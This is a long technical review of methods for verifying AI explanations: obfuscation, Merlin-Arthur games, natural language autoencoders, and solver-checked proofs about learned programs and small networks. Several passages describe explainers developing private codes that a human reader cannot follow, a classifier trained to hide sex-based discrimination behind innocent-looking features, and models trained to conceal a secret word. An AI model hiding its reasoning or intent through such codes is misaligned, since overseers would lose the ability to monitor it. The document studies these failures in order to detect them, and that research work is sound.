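Cryptographers later turned to a weaker property, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and the same behaviour, an efficient reader can't tell their obfuscated versions apart. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai presented a construction based on assumptions that are widely regarded as plausible. If someone padded the thermostat to the length of its twin and used this construction to obfuscate both, no efficient reader could tell which was which. But obfuscation preserves a program's behaviour, so anyone could still run either version at all 40 temperatures and learn everything about what it does.

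With many inputs, even a short and unobfuscated program can keep a secret:

```
if G(x) = y then cool else heat
```

`x` stands for 100 yes-or-no inputs, and `y` is a fixed string of 200 bits. `G` is a pseudorandom generator, a function that turns 100 bits into 200 bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. If the programmer computed `y` by applying `G` to some input, the program cools at that input. If the programmer picked `y` at random, almost certainly no input produces it, since `G` has at most $2^{100}$ outputs among $2^{200}$ possible strings, and the program always heats. An efficient reader who could tell whether the cooling branch ever runs could therefore distinguish the generator's output from random bits, so no such reader exists if `G` is secure.

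A patient person can still simulate this program on any given input, so being able to predict each output is different from being able to say whether a certain output ever occurs. In a decision tree, the trigger would be visible, because a tree that cools at exactly one input has a branch whose tests specify that input.

If secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but can't prove, no comprehension guarantee can cover every question about every program in a language that can express `G`. This holds for any efficient reader, however clever. A guarantee therefore has to limit the language, the programs or the questions. The argument gives no reason to think that programs found by search are usually this hard to analyse, and there is no obvious reason why rewarding good driving or fast scheduling would produce programs that are cryptographically hard to analyse.

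### What the complexity measure ranks

The definition of Barceló and colleagues compares classes of models by their hardest members, so it can't rank two programs in the same language, such as the thermostat and its twin. A network with two units belongs to the hardest class in the table even though a person can analyse it by hand. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge the focus on the worst case as a limitation and suggest looking for quantities that better describe how hard a model is to analyse in practice.

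Writing a program in a longer form can also make it score better on this measure, because polynomial time is relative to the length of the model. Suppose a program with 20 yes-or-no inputs is written out as a complete table, with one row for each of the 1,048,576 combinations of input values. The 20 inputs have the same number of subsets, so trying every subset against every row takes about the square of the table's length. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is therefore in P for complete tables, while it is NP-complete for decision trees. By the definition, a million-row table belongs to a strictly more interpretable class than a tree with ten tests. Unfolding a vote of trees into one large tree has a similar effect.

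What is hard for a computer also differs from what is hard for a person. A computer can find the smallest sufficient reason among 400 inputs in well under a millisecond by sorting their contributions, but few people would want to do this by hand. The same problem is NP-complete for trees, yet anyone can solve it for the heating controller at a glance.

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability matches the folk wisdom that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than networks. They don't claim to have found the right notion. The match is good, but the folk wisdom is largely untested, so the match is weak evidence that the measure tracks understanding.

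The theorems are more useful as a guide to faithful explanations. A sufficient reason is guaranteed to be faithful to the decision it explains, because it holds for every value of the other inputs. The tables show for which models software can reliably check or find such reasons quickly.

None of these papers tests whether people struggle with the same questions as machines. The two versions of the heating controller would suit such a test because they behave identically but, by the theorems, differ in which questions are hard to compute. If human difficulty follows computational difficulty, people given larger examples of this kind should find smallest sufficient reasons faster in the linear version and count completions faster in the tree.

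## Games between an explainer and a reader

In LINT, one language model explains a program and another rebuilds it from the explanation. If the rebuilt program behaves like the original, this shows only that the explanation contained enough information to rebuild it. That information may be in a form no person would recognise, because the two models succeed or fail together whether or not anyone else can follow the explanation. LINT tries to prevent this with style constraints and a verifier that enforces them. Another approach, borrowed from the theory of interactive proofs, adds a player that scores by misleading the reader.

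### Private codes

An explainer could describe the thermostat with "It heats at 3 degrees" and a simpler program, which heats below 18 degrees and never cools, with "It heats at 4 degrees". Both sentences are plain English and true of both programs. A reader that has learned this convention rebuilds the right program every time, so the action agreement is 1.0. But a person who doesn't know the convention can't tell from either sentence whether the program ever cools.

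Such a code can arise without planning when two models train together, because training reinforces any convention that raises their score. The GPT-4 sessions in the LINT tests never trained together, so they are unlikely to share a code.

An explainer can also restate the program line by line in ordinary words, which gives the reader instructions instead of the program's meaning. LINT's constraints forbid this.

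### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the private-code problem for image classifiers. Suppose photos of boats and photos of islands all contain sea and sky. An explainer picks one part of a photo, and a classifier that sees only this part has to name the class. If the explainer always picks the sea for boats and the sky for islands, the classifier can get every photo right from parts that have nothing to do with the difference between boats and islands.

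The remedy uses three players. Merlin, the honest explainer, picks a part of the photo that should lead to the right class, while Morgana, the dishonest one, picks a part that should lead to the wrong class. Arthur, the classifier, doesn't know who picked the part he sees, and he may answer "Don't know". Both explainers can pick only what is in the photo.

Morgana can exploit the code by showing Arthur the sky from a photo of a boat, so that he answers "island". Training then teaches Arthur to answer "Don't know" to sea and sky, and the code stops working for Merlin too. Merlin now does better by showing features that occur in only one class, such as a sail.

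Two success rates describe how well this works. Completeness is the chance that Arthur names the right class when Merlin picks. Soundness is the chance that he avoids naming the wrong class when Morgana picks. A tester can measure both on ordinary test data.

The theorems turn these rates into a bound on how informative Merlin's choices are. Write $c(x)$ for the class of input $x$ and $M(y)$ for the feature that Merlin picks from input $y$. The average precision of Merlin is

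$$\Pr(M)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\Pr_{x}\big(c(x)=c(y)\mid x\text{ contains }M(y)\big)\Big].$$

This is the sufficiency measure of Dasgupta and colleagues, with the true class in place of the program's action. It is just as hard to estimate directly when few inputs share a feature, a problem that completeness and soundness don't have.

### The bound and its assumptions

The simplest theorem assumes a perfect Morgana, who finds a misleading feature whenever one exists. Suppose that the best possible Arthur fails on a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs, because Merlin doesn't convince him or Morgana fools him. Among the remaining inputs, every feature that Merlin picks determines the class with certainty.

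The proof is short. Suppose Merlin convinces Arthur that a photo shows a boat by picking out a sail, and the same sail appears in a photo of an island. Morgana could then fool Arthur by picking the sail from the island photo, so the island photo is one of those set aside.

But the few inputs set aside can make a big difference to precision. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 pictures. The first class has six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur fails only on the two pictures with six objects, a seventh of the total. Yet each fish and each fruit appears in exactly one picture of each class, so knowing that a picture contains a particular one doesn't help in guessing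 its class, and Merlin's precision is only 0.5.

Wäldchen and colleagues call this quirk asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number $\kappa$. Roughly, $\kappa$ is large if some set of features is concentrated in a few inputs of one class but spread over many inputs of the other. In the example, $\kappa$ is 6.

Their main theorem includes $\kappa$ and doesn't require perfect players. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the largest share of either class on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur, and $\epsilon_s$ the largest share on which Morgana fools him. Let $B$ be the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate $\alpha$ compares Morgana with Merlin on inputs that contain a feature with which Merlin convinces Arthur, and it is 1 if she succeeds as often as he does. Finally, let $q=\kappa\epsilon_s/\alpha$, which is Morgana's success rate scaled up to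 allow for crowded features and for a weak Morgana. Then

$$\Pr(M)\ge 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{q}{1-\epsilon_c+q/B}.$$

Suppose the classes are equally common, both error rates are 2%, and $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ are 1. The average precision is then at least 0.96, so Merlin picks a feature with a precision of at least 0.8 for at least 80% of inputs. Telling two equally common classes apart takes one bit of information, and Merlin's features provide at least 0.76 bits on average.

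The guarantee weakens quickly under less favourable assumptions. With $\kappa=6$, the precision is at least 0.87 and the information at least 0.45 bits. With $\kappa=50$, the bound on precision falls below 0.5, the precision that useless features would achieve anyway. If $\kappa$ is 1 but Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, the precision is at least 0.81.

The guarantee therefore depends heavily on two numbers that a tester can't read directly from the results. Wäldchen and colleagues say they can't currently confirm whether a data set has a small $\kappa$, but they prove that $\kappa$ never exceeds the number of features in one input. This bound is useful for small tables. If Merlin may show only one of 12 columns, $\kappa$ is at most 12, and error rates of 2% still guarantee a precision of 0.78. But an image of 28 by 28 pixels has up to 784 positions for a patch of fixed size.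 With $\kappa=784$, a guaranteed precision of 0.9 would require Morgana to fool Arthur on fewer than about one in 9,000 inputs. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that finding a set of features with a large $\kappa$ would be computationally hard for Merlin, even where one exists, but they leave this open.

The relative success rate is also easier to control for tables. A census table with 14 columns has 3,432 combinations of seven columns, and Morgana can try them all. Images have too many possible features to search exhaustively, so one has to assume that an algorithm as powerful as Merlin's will find misleading features about as often as Merlin finds helpful ones.

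### Hiding the reason for a decision

In one experiment, Wäldchen and colleagues tried to make the system discriminate in secret. They used census records with 12 columns and trained the players to accept only men. They let Merlin show one column per person and penalised it for showing the "sex" column.

Without Morgana, Merlin showed the education column for men and the working hours for women, and Arthur inferred the person's sex from the choice of column. Anyone who inspected the explanations would have thought the decisions depended on education and working hours. When training required high soundness, the same penalty no longer kept Merlin from showing "sex". A larger penalty did, but accuracy fell to 0.45, so the discrimination stopped as well.

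They got this result after removing the columns for marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When the table included these columns, Merlin could use them to convey the person's sex. The game removes codes that the players invent, but Morgana can't stop Merlin from using a correlation that exists in the data.

Wäldchen and colleagues also compared the bound with measured precision on handwritten digits, where the task was to distinguish 2 from 4 or 6 from 9. The data set contained 13 images with one pixel pattern that Merlin had picked from a 4, and all 13 were 4s. When they assumed that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ were moderate constants, the bound always stayed below the measured precision. It was close for large patterns but much too low for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. They take this as evidence for the assumption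 and call for tests on other data.

The guarantee applies to a classifier built around the game, in which Arthur sees only the chosen feature. It doesn't provide a way to explain an existing policy. It also measures how informative a feature is about the class, not whether a person can understand it. A scatter of pixels that occurs only in images of the digit 4 has perfect precision, but a person may not recognize anything in it.

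*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem by moving the game from pixels to concepts. A separate model turns each image into a list of concepts, and Merlin and Morgana then each select a few. Arthur is a nonlinear network, so it can represent rules such as XOR, unlike the linear classifiers that people often use with concepts. Turan and colleagues report that the method outperformed both pixel-based games and standard concept-based models on complex images.

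The theory still applies if we take one class at a time and ask whether an image belongs to that class or to any other. But Turan and colleagues state that $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ can't in general be estimated from data, and they use the bound to motivate their criterion without measuring it. Using concepts also requires assuming that a concept labelled "wheel" corresponds to what people call a wheel, which the game doesn't check. This is the soundness of translation that Barbiero and colleagues had to assume.

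### Describing a network in English

The largest experiments with explainers and readers come from work on language models, and they don't include a Morgana. While a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or piece of a word. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in English. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. This is the same round trip as in LINT, except that the two models train together to minimise

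$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h-\text{AR}(z)\big\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $\text{AR}$ is the reconstructor. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. Their autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable, or even related to the activation's content. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved, so a private code is a practical concern. They now first train both models on summaries written by Claude, and they penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. They think enough optimisation pressure would probably make the descriptions unreadable again, although they haven't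 seen this happen since.

They checked the readable descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, as expected if the information is mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words. Denamganaï (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, using a publicly released autoencoder. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction by 2% of its distance from the reconstruction for a different conversation. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15%. However, one paraphrase in 20 moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and one cannot tell from the text which paraphrases will do this.

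These descriptions are in something close to plain English, but they are not always true. According to *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's announcement of the method, the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. Scores on five tests with known answers rose during training, though sometimes only a little (on one test, from 83% to 86%). But the quality of the writing declined, and the rate of false claims about the text that the model was reading stayed roughly flat. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions.

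Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and not relying on individual claims. They also tested whether the reconstructor could be used to detect false claims, by deleting one claim at a time. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge single claims.

### Identifying without describing

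*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the test itself. In its example, an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right activation from those two words alone. If so, replacing the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording shifts the reconstructed numbers.

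Šekrst and Geld contrast this with a test by intervention. When researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas. They replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had played some other role, the replacement would probably not have had this effect, so the intervention tested a claim about the feature's role in a way that reconstruction does not.

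*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment showing that reconstruction can succeed even when few of the explanation's claims are true. The experimenters trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, starting one from Claude's normal summaries and the other from statements Claude had deliberately made false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second autoencoder's claims were still implausible. The first autoencoder's claims were mostly implausible too, with the plausible share falling from 21% to 7.6% during training.

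The false descriptions nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may explain most of the result. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraphs of the normal summaries, which deal with the end of the text, reached 67%. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* also suggests that false claims could follow patterns that the reconstructor learns to decode, forming a private code made of ordinary sentences. The experiment used one small model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (61%), but 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were correct.

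Denamganaï measured the gap between identifying an activation and describing it. For each of 40 conversations, a test compared the autoencoder's description, treated as the true one, with each of eight rivals. In place of a human reader, the test used the reconstructor to turn each description back into an activation, then picked the description whose activation was closer to the real one. When the rivals were descriptions of other conversations, the test picked the autoencoder's description in all 320 comparisons.

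The result was very different when the rivals were copies of the true account with one, two or four claims changed. The true account won 56% to 64% of these comparisons. With one false claim it won 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 73%, which includes chance. In one case, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". Such changes increased the angle between the reconstructed and the real activation by 0.06 degrees on average. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, so rewording the true account harmed the reconstruction more than making claims false with small changes in wording.

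This test favours the autoencoder in one respect, because the stand-in reader compares accounts with the real activation, which no human reader can do. It may be too harsh in another, because Denamganaï assumes that the autoencoder's own description is true, and such descriptions contain many false claims. If the original account wrongly mentions trademarks, changing the word to "copyright" replaces one falsehood with another, and there is no reason to expect either account to win. The results of some comparisons could therefore be random, however good the reader is. The test also covers only claims that one can check against the conversation. It leaves out claims about what the model plans or intends, which matter most to people who monitor it.

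### What better training can fix

The descriptions can still be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported several of them by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to a different rhyme about half of the time. Descriptions also led the team to a possible explanation for why an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and they later found faulty training data that fitted it.

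The descriptions also change as expected when activations are added and subtracted. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations in the pattern of "king minus man plus woman". At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word (here, "queen"), and almost none mentioned the subtracted one. They also used the autoencoder to describe how the activations of models trained to conceal a secret word differed from those of the original model. For most of these models, the descriptions revealed the word. The word doesn't appear in the prompt, so a summary of the prompt couldn't have revealed it.

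*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tests how well descriptions of a model's activations help with auditing. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B had to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions brought out information that the model had but didn't use when answering from the text.

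All the scores rose steeply at the start of training. After that, some kept rising while others fell, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an auditor with information useful for reconstruction. In the extreme case, the verbalizer could repeat the text the model was reading, much as an explainer could copy out a program line by line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already find that descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. A limit of under 500 tokens keeps their verbalizer from copying all of a longer text.

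Bazzani and Mossing then improved the method. They gave activations from several layers and from earlier positions in the text to the verbalizer. In a short final phase of training, they also had another language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the descriptions picked up fewer of the concepts that researchers had injected into the model. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague, because a claim such as "the model is processing text" is always true and so earns the reward while carrying no information.

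Denamganaï proposes adding a term to the training objective that rewards the models for ranking a true account above closely matched false ones. A small classifier attached to the reconstructor already separates true accounts from reworded ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% for the reconstructor's usual measure. Nobody has reported testing the classifier on false claims. If it does as well on them, the reconstructions contain the information needed to detect false claims, and only the usual measure fails to capture it.

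These replies are strongest for claims that someone can check. There is less progress on claims about why a model did something. In one of Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the question is whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which they determine by removing the hint and asking again. The score on this test didn't improve after the early phase of training, and the changes to the method didn't help. They suspect that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

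### A dishonest explainer for programs

LINT is less vulnerable to false claims than the autoencoders because it compares behaviour. If an explanation includes the false claim that the thermostat cools only above 30 degrees, a reader that relies on it will build a program that is wrong at six of the 40 temperatures, and the agreement will drop to 85%. But a false claim about purpose, such as that the thermostat stops heating at 18 degrees to protect the boiler, does not lower the agreement.

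LINT has no Morgana to stop private codes. One could add her as follows, though this is only an illustration, not a published result. An honest and a dishonest explainer each write a few statements about the same program, and software rejects any false statement. The reader gets one set without knowing which explainer wrote it. For each state in a sample, the reader predicts the program's action or answers "Don't know". The score consists of two numbers, the share of correct predictions with the honest explainer and the share of wrong predictions with the dishonest one.

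In this game, the code of 3 and 4 degrees fails. The dishonest explainer misleads the reader about the thermostat by writing "It heats at 4 degrees", which is true. A reader that relies on the code concludes that the program never cools and gets 15 of the 40 temperatures wrong. The reader has to ignore the code to be safe, so the honest explainer has to mention what happens above 24 degrees.

Omissions can also mislead a reader. Suppose the reader assumes that the thermostat does nothing at any temperature the statements don't cover. The honest explainer then needs only two statements, "It heats below 18" and "It cools above 24", to give the reader 40 correct predictions. But the dishonest explainer can write only "It does nothing at 20 degrees", and the reader gets 33 temperatures wrong. A more careful reader answers "Don't know" wherever no statement applies. The dishonest explainer can't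 mislead this reader, but the honest explainer needs a third statement, about the temperatures from 18 to 24.

The check for truth is essential because a language model can write a false statement, such as that the thermostat heats above 24, whereas Morgana in the original game can only show Arthur what is in the photo. A reader who couldn't check such statements would have to answer "Don't know" to everything. For a small program, software can test them by running the program in every state, and for some larger programs, solvers can prove them.

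The theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues wouldn't automatically apply to this version. It covers two classes and features that occur in a population of inputs, so the inputs would have to become a population of programs and the features would have to become statements that are true of them. Nobody knows how large $\kappa$ would be for sentences about programs. The result would also depend on whether the dishonest explainer is as capable as the honest one, because a weak dishonest explainer would make almost any explanation look safe.

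The honest explainer could still pass on instructions even if the dishonest one were perfect, because a word-for-word rendering of the code is true and covers every state. A score of this kind would therefore still need LINT's constraints on style, or human readers.

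## Machine-checked proofs that an explanation is faithful

Software can reject a dishonest explainer's false statements by checking a proof that covers every input instead of a sample. Engineers have long used such proofs for ordinary programs, and researchers have recently started applying them to learned programs and neural networks.

### Checking two programs against each other

Suppose a reader rebuilds the thermostat from an explanation. Write $P$ for the original program and $P'$ for the rebuilt one. To prove that they agree, a tester gives an SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions has a solution, the description of a disagreement:

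$$0\le t\le 39\quad\text{and}\quad P(t)\ne P'(t).$$

If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", no temperature meets both conditions, so the programs agree on every input.

The padded twin passes this test. The original has three paths from start to action and the twin has six, which makes 18 pairs of paths. In 12 of these pairs the two programs choose different actions, but each pair requires contradictory conditions, such as a temperature both below 18 and above 24. The solver rules these pairs out by logic, without trying individual temperatures. The same proof would work for a sensor that reports fractions of a degree, where nobody could try every case.

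If the rebuilt program omits the cooling, the solver returns a counterexample, such as 25 degrees. This is more useful to a person than an agreement score of 62.5%, because it points to the missing part. But it doesn't show how common the problem is, since an explanation fails the check whether it is wrong at one temperature or at 15 temperatures. The tester can then narrow the range to 0 to 24 degrees, and the solver proves that the faulty explanation is correct within that range.

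Approximate explanations can also get a precise guarantee in this way. Someone might describe the CartPole line without its smallest term, which is for the cart's position. The shorter rule sometimes chooses a different action, for example when the position is 1, the pole's angular velocity is −0.1 and the other two inputs are zero. But as long as the cart stays within 2.4 units of the centre, the missing term can't change the sum by more than 0.744. Within that range, the two rules always agree when the shorter sum is at least 0.75 away from zero, so a reader only needs to distrust the shorter rule when its sum is closer to zero than that.

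In LINT, a machine-checked proof could replace sampled action agreement, but it would apply to the program rebuilt from the explanation, not to the English text itself. Suppose the explanation says only that the thermostat heats below 18 degrees and "stops the room from getting too warm". A language model that knows about thermostats may guess 24 degrees and match the original program exactly, although the explanation never mentions that number.

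For general-purpose languages, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an explanation is faithful, and even for simpler languages a solver may run out of time.

### An audit of 174 learned programs

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) applies the solver Z3 to learned programs for a simulated steel mill. The mill thins a hot slab in a series of passes. Before each pass, the program chooses how much thickness to remove, how long to wait and how fast to roll. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the programs in Python and revised them based on their performance in the simulator.

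The audit checks each program against 11 short statements, for example that the program never rolls the slab thinner than the target. Each proved statement is a partial but completely faithful explanation of the program. Z3 proved three safety statements for all 174 programs, and the whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per program.

These three proofs reveal little about the individual programs, though. The simulator gives every program a list of permitted reductions, which already excludes anything beyond the mill's limit or the target thickness. Z3 proves that every reduction on the list is safe, so any program that chooses only from the list passes.

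Statements that compare two situations are more informative, such as the statement that a higher rolling force never leads to a higher speed. To check it, Siboni and colleagues translate the program into logic twice, give the two copies inputs that differ only in the force, and have Z3 search for a violation. Z3 proved the statement for 45 programs and found counterexamples for two. It couldn't decide the other 127 because they contain code that the translator doesn't support. An equivalence check is similar, but it translates two different programs and gives them the same input.

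The audit also produced false proofs. An early version proved for 63 programs, including the best one, that a thicker slab gets at least as large a reduction as a thinner one. But with a target of 5 mm, the best program removes 2.0 mm from a slab of 7.00 mm and only 0.7 mm from a slab of 7.05 mm. The translator couldn't handle the code that chooses the reduction and kept an old value of zero, so Z3's proof was about a program that never removes anything. Tests on 207 inputs also missed the violation. Siboni and colleagues corrected the translator, and the statement is now tested rather than proved for all 174 programs.

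A machine-checked proof may depend on assumptions that the machine has not checked. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system for writing proofs about neural networks in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step of a proof. The system separates the claims that Lean has checked from unproved assumptions about outside software.

A program can satisfy every proved safety property and still fail at its task. In one test, the best steel program had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and got it to 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm slightly exceeded the 3.4 mm limit for a single pass, so the program output a reduction of 0.5 mm instead. The mill ignores any reduction below 1 mm, so the slab did not change, and the program repeated the same output until time ran out. It got stuck in 5 of 42 unfamiliar situations. The safety proofs still held because a program that does nothing never rolls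 a slab too thin, and none of the 11 statements required progress.

The same program has a useless branch, like those in the padded thermostat. According to a comment in the code, this branch cautiously splits the remaining reduction into two passes. But it would run only if one pass could finish the reduction, and in that case an earlier line has already ordered the final pass. Someone who trusted the comment would expect two gentle passes at the end but see only one. A solver can prove that the branch never runs, which a person reading the code can easily miss.

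### Short proofs about small networks

A neural network has no branches to read, so an explanation of one is usually a simpler description of how it works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test such descriptions by using them to prove guarantees about the network's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

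Gross and colleagues studied the weights and found that these networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most attention. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. They then wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy for a given network.

The simplest strategy is to run the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Other strategies use the explanation to reduce the computation. One relies on attention averaging over the inputs. To prove that the network handles the sequence 5, 9, 40, 12 correctly, it is enough to check simpler sequences with the same maximum and last number, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. There are far fewer of these simpler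 sequences because each contains at most three different numbers.

Even shorter proofs leave out parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, and assume those parts have the worst possible effect. An inaccurate explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 0.999 |
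| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 0.953 |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 0.702 |
| The same, without regrouping shared terms | 2 million | 8,000 | 0.349 |
| Use a simplified attention pattern | 2 million | 4,000 | 0.316 |

The first step reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. After that, small reductions in work lower accuracy a lot.

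Much of this loss comes from combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose one part of a network contributes $-10y$ to a result, another contributes $10y$, and $y$ is 0 or 1. The total is always 0. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets −10, because it uses $y=1$ for the first part and $y=0$ for the second. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on $y$ can group the two terms before taking the worst case. Such a regrouping raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702.

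Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, which is the number of values one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely if the structure assumed in the proof is right. With no assumed structure, one needs a value for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion values. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Part of this relation is probably built in, because a proof that checks fewer cases has to assume more structure. Unexplained dimensionality also does not measure whether a person could grasp the description. A description with 8,000 unexplained values is far better than one with a billion, but it is still too large for anyone to keep in mind.

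There is better evidence that faithfulness is linked to stronger guarantees. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, an assumption that fits some of the 151 networks better than others. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for the networks that the assumption fitted better. For one type of proof, the quality of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

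Every simplification also leaves small errors that look like noise, and the problem of bounding their total is likely to get worse in larger networks. A hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the attention calculation separately, the proved bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, making the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors stay small. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave them no really new insights into these networks.

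Later papers apply compact proofs to somewhat harder tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses them to settle a disagreement over how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. It turns the rival explanations into proofs and compares their lengths and guarantees. The paper's new explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs. This is a good use of the method because the result doesn't depend on which style of explanation a judge prefers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly interprets compact proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

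People have written these proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to using the proofs for larger models. The paper explores deriving a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that learns features shared by several layers of a network.

### Certified circuits

Another kind of explanation identifies a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly does a particular job. Researchers test a circuit by replacing the activity of the rest of the network with fixed values and checking, usually on a sample of inputs, whether the output stays about the same.

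Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove it for whole regions of inputs. Write $f_G$ for the full network and $f_C$ for the circuit with the rest fixed. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z)-f_G(z)\|\le\delta$$

for every input $z$ in the region, for instance every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. To check this, Hadad and colleagues place the network and the circuit side by side, feed both the same input and have a verifier bound the difference between their outputs. This is the thermostat check again, with a tolerance $\delta$ in place of exact agreement.

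They also certify robustness to patching, which means setting the values of the parts outside the circuit. A circuit may look faithful only because someone set all the other parts to zero, which might never happen in the real network. A patching-robust circuit stays within the tolerance for every combination of values that the other parts can take when the input is in a stated region.

The experiments used small image classifiers for handwritten digits, everyday objects, traffic signs and aircraft taxiing. Finding one input-robust circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, and finding a patching-robust one took between 3 and 90. Sampling-based methods took less than a second, but only 9.5% to 46.5% of their circuits were input-robust, and 33% to 63% were patching-robust. All the certified circuits were robust, since only those that passed the check were accepted. They weren't much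 larger, with 15.8 neurons compared with 12.6 for the digits. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

People generally prefer small circuits, but it isn't obvious what "smallest" should mean. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two yes-or-no inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It has six parts, and its output is "yes" if an odd number of them are on:

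- Part 1 copies $x_2$.
- Parts 2 and 3 both copy $x_1$.
- Parts 4 and 5 are both on when exactly one input is on.
- Part 6 is always off.

The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs $x_2$. Parts 1, 2 and 3 together form a faithful circuit, and removing any one of them makes it unfaithful. But removing parts 2 and 3 together leaves a faithful circuit, part 1 alone, because the two cancel. A search that removes one part at a time would therefore stop too early. Hadad and colleagues prove that such a search does not stop too early if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, and they give conditions under which this holds.

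Parts 2 and 4 also form a faithful circuit, and removing either part would make it unfaithful. In this circuit the network computes $x_2$ by comparing two signals, while in the circuit with only part 1 it copies $x_2$. A solver could prove that both circuits match the network on every input, although they describe different mechanisms. Several incompatible explanations can therefore be proved faithful, and choosing the smallest is a convention rather than a finding about the network.

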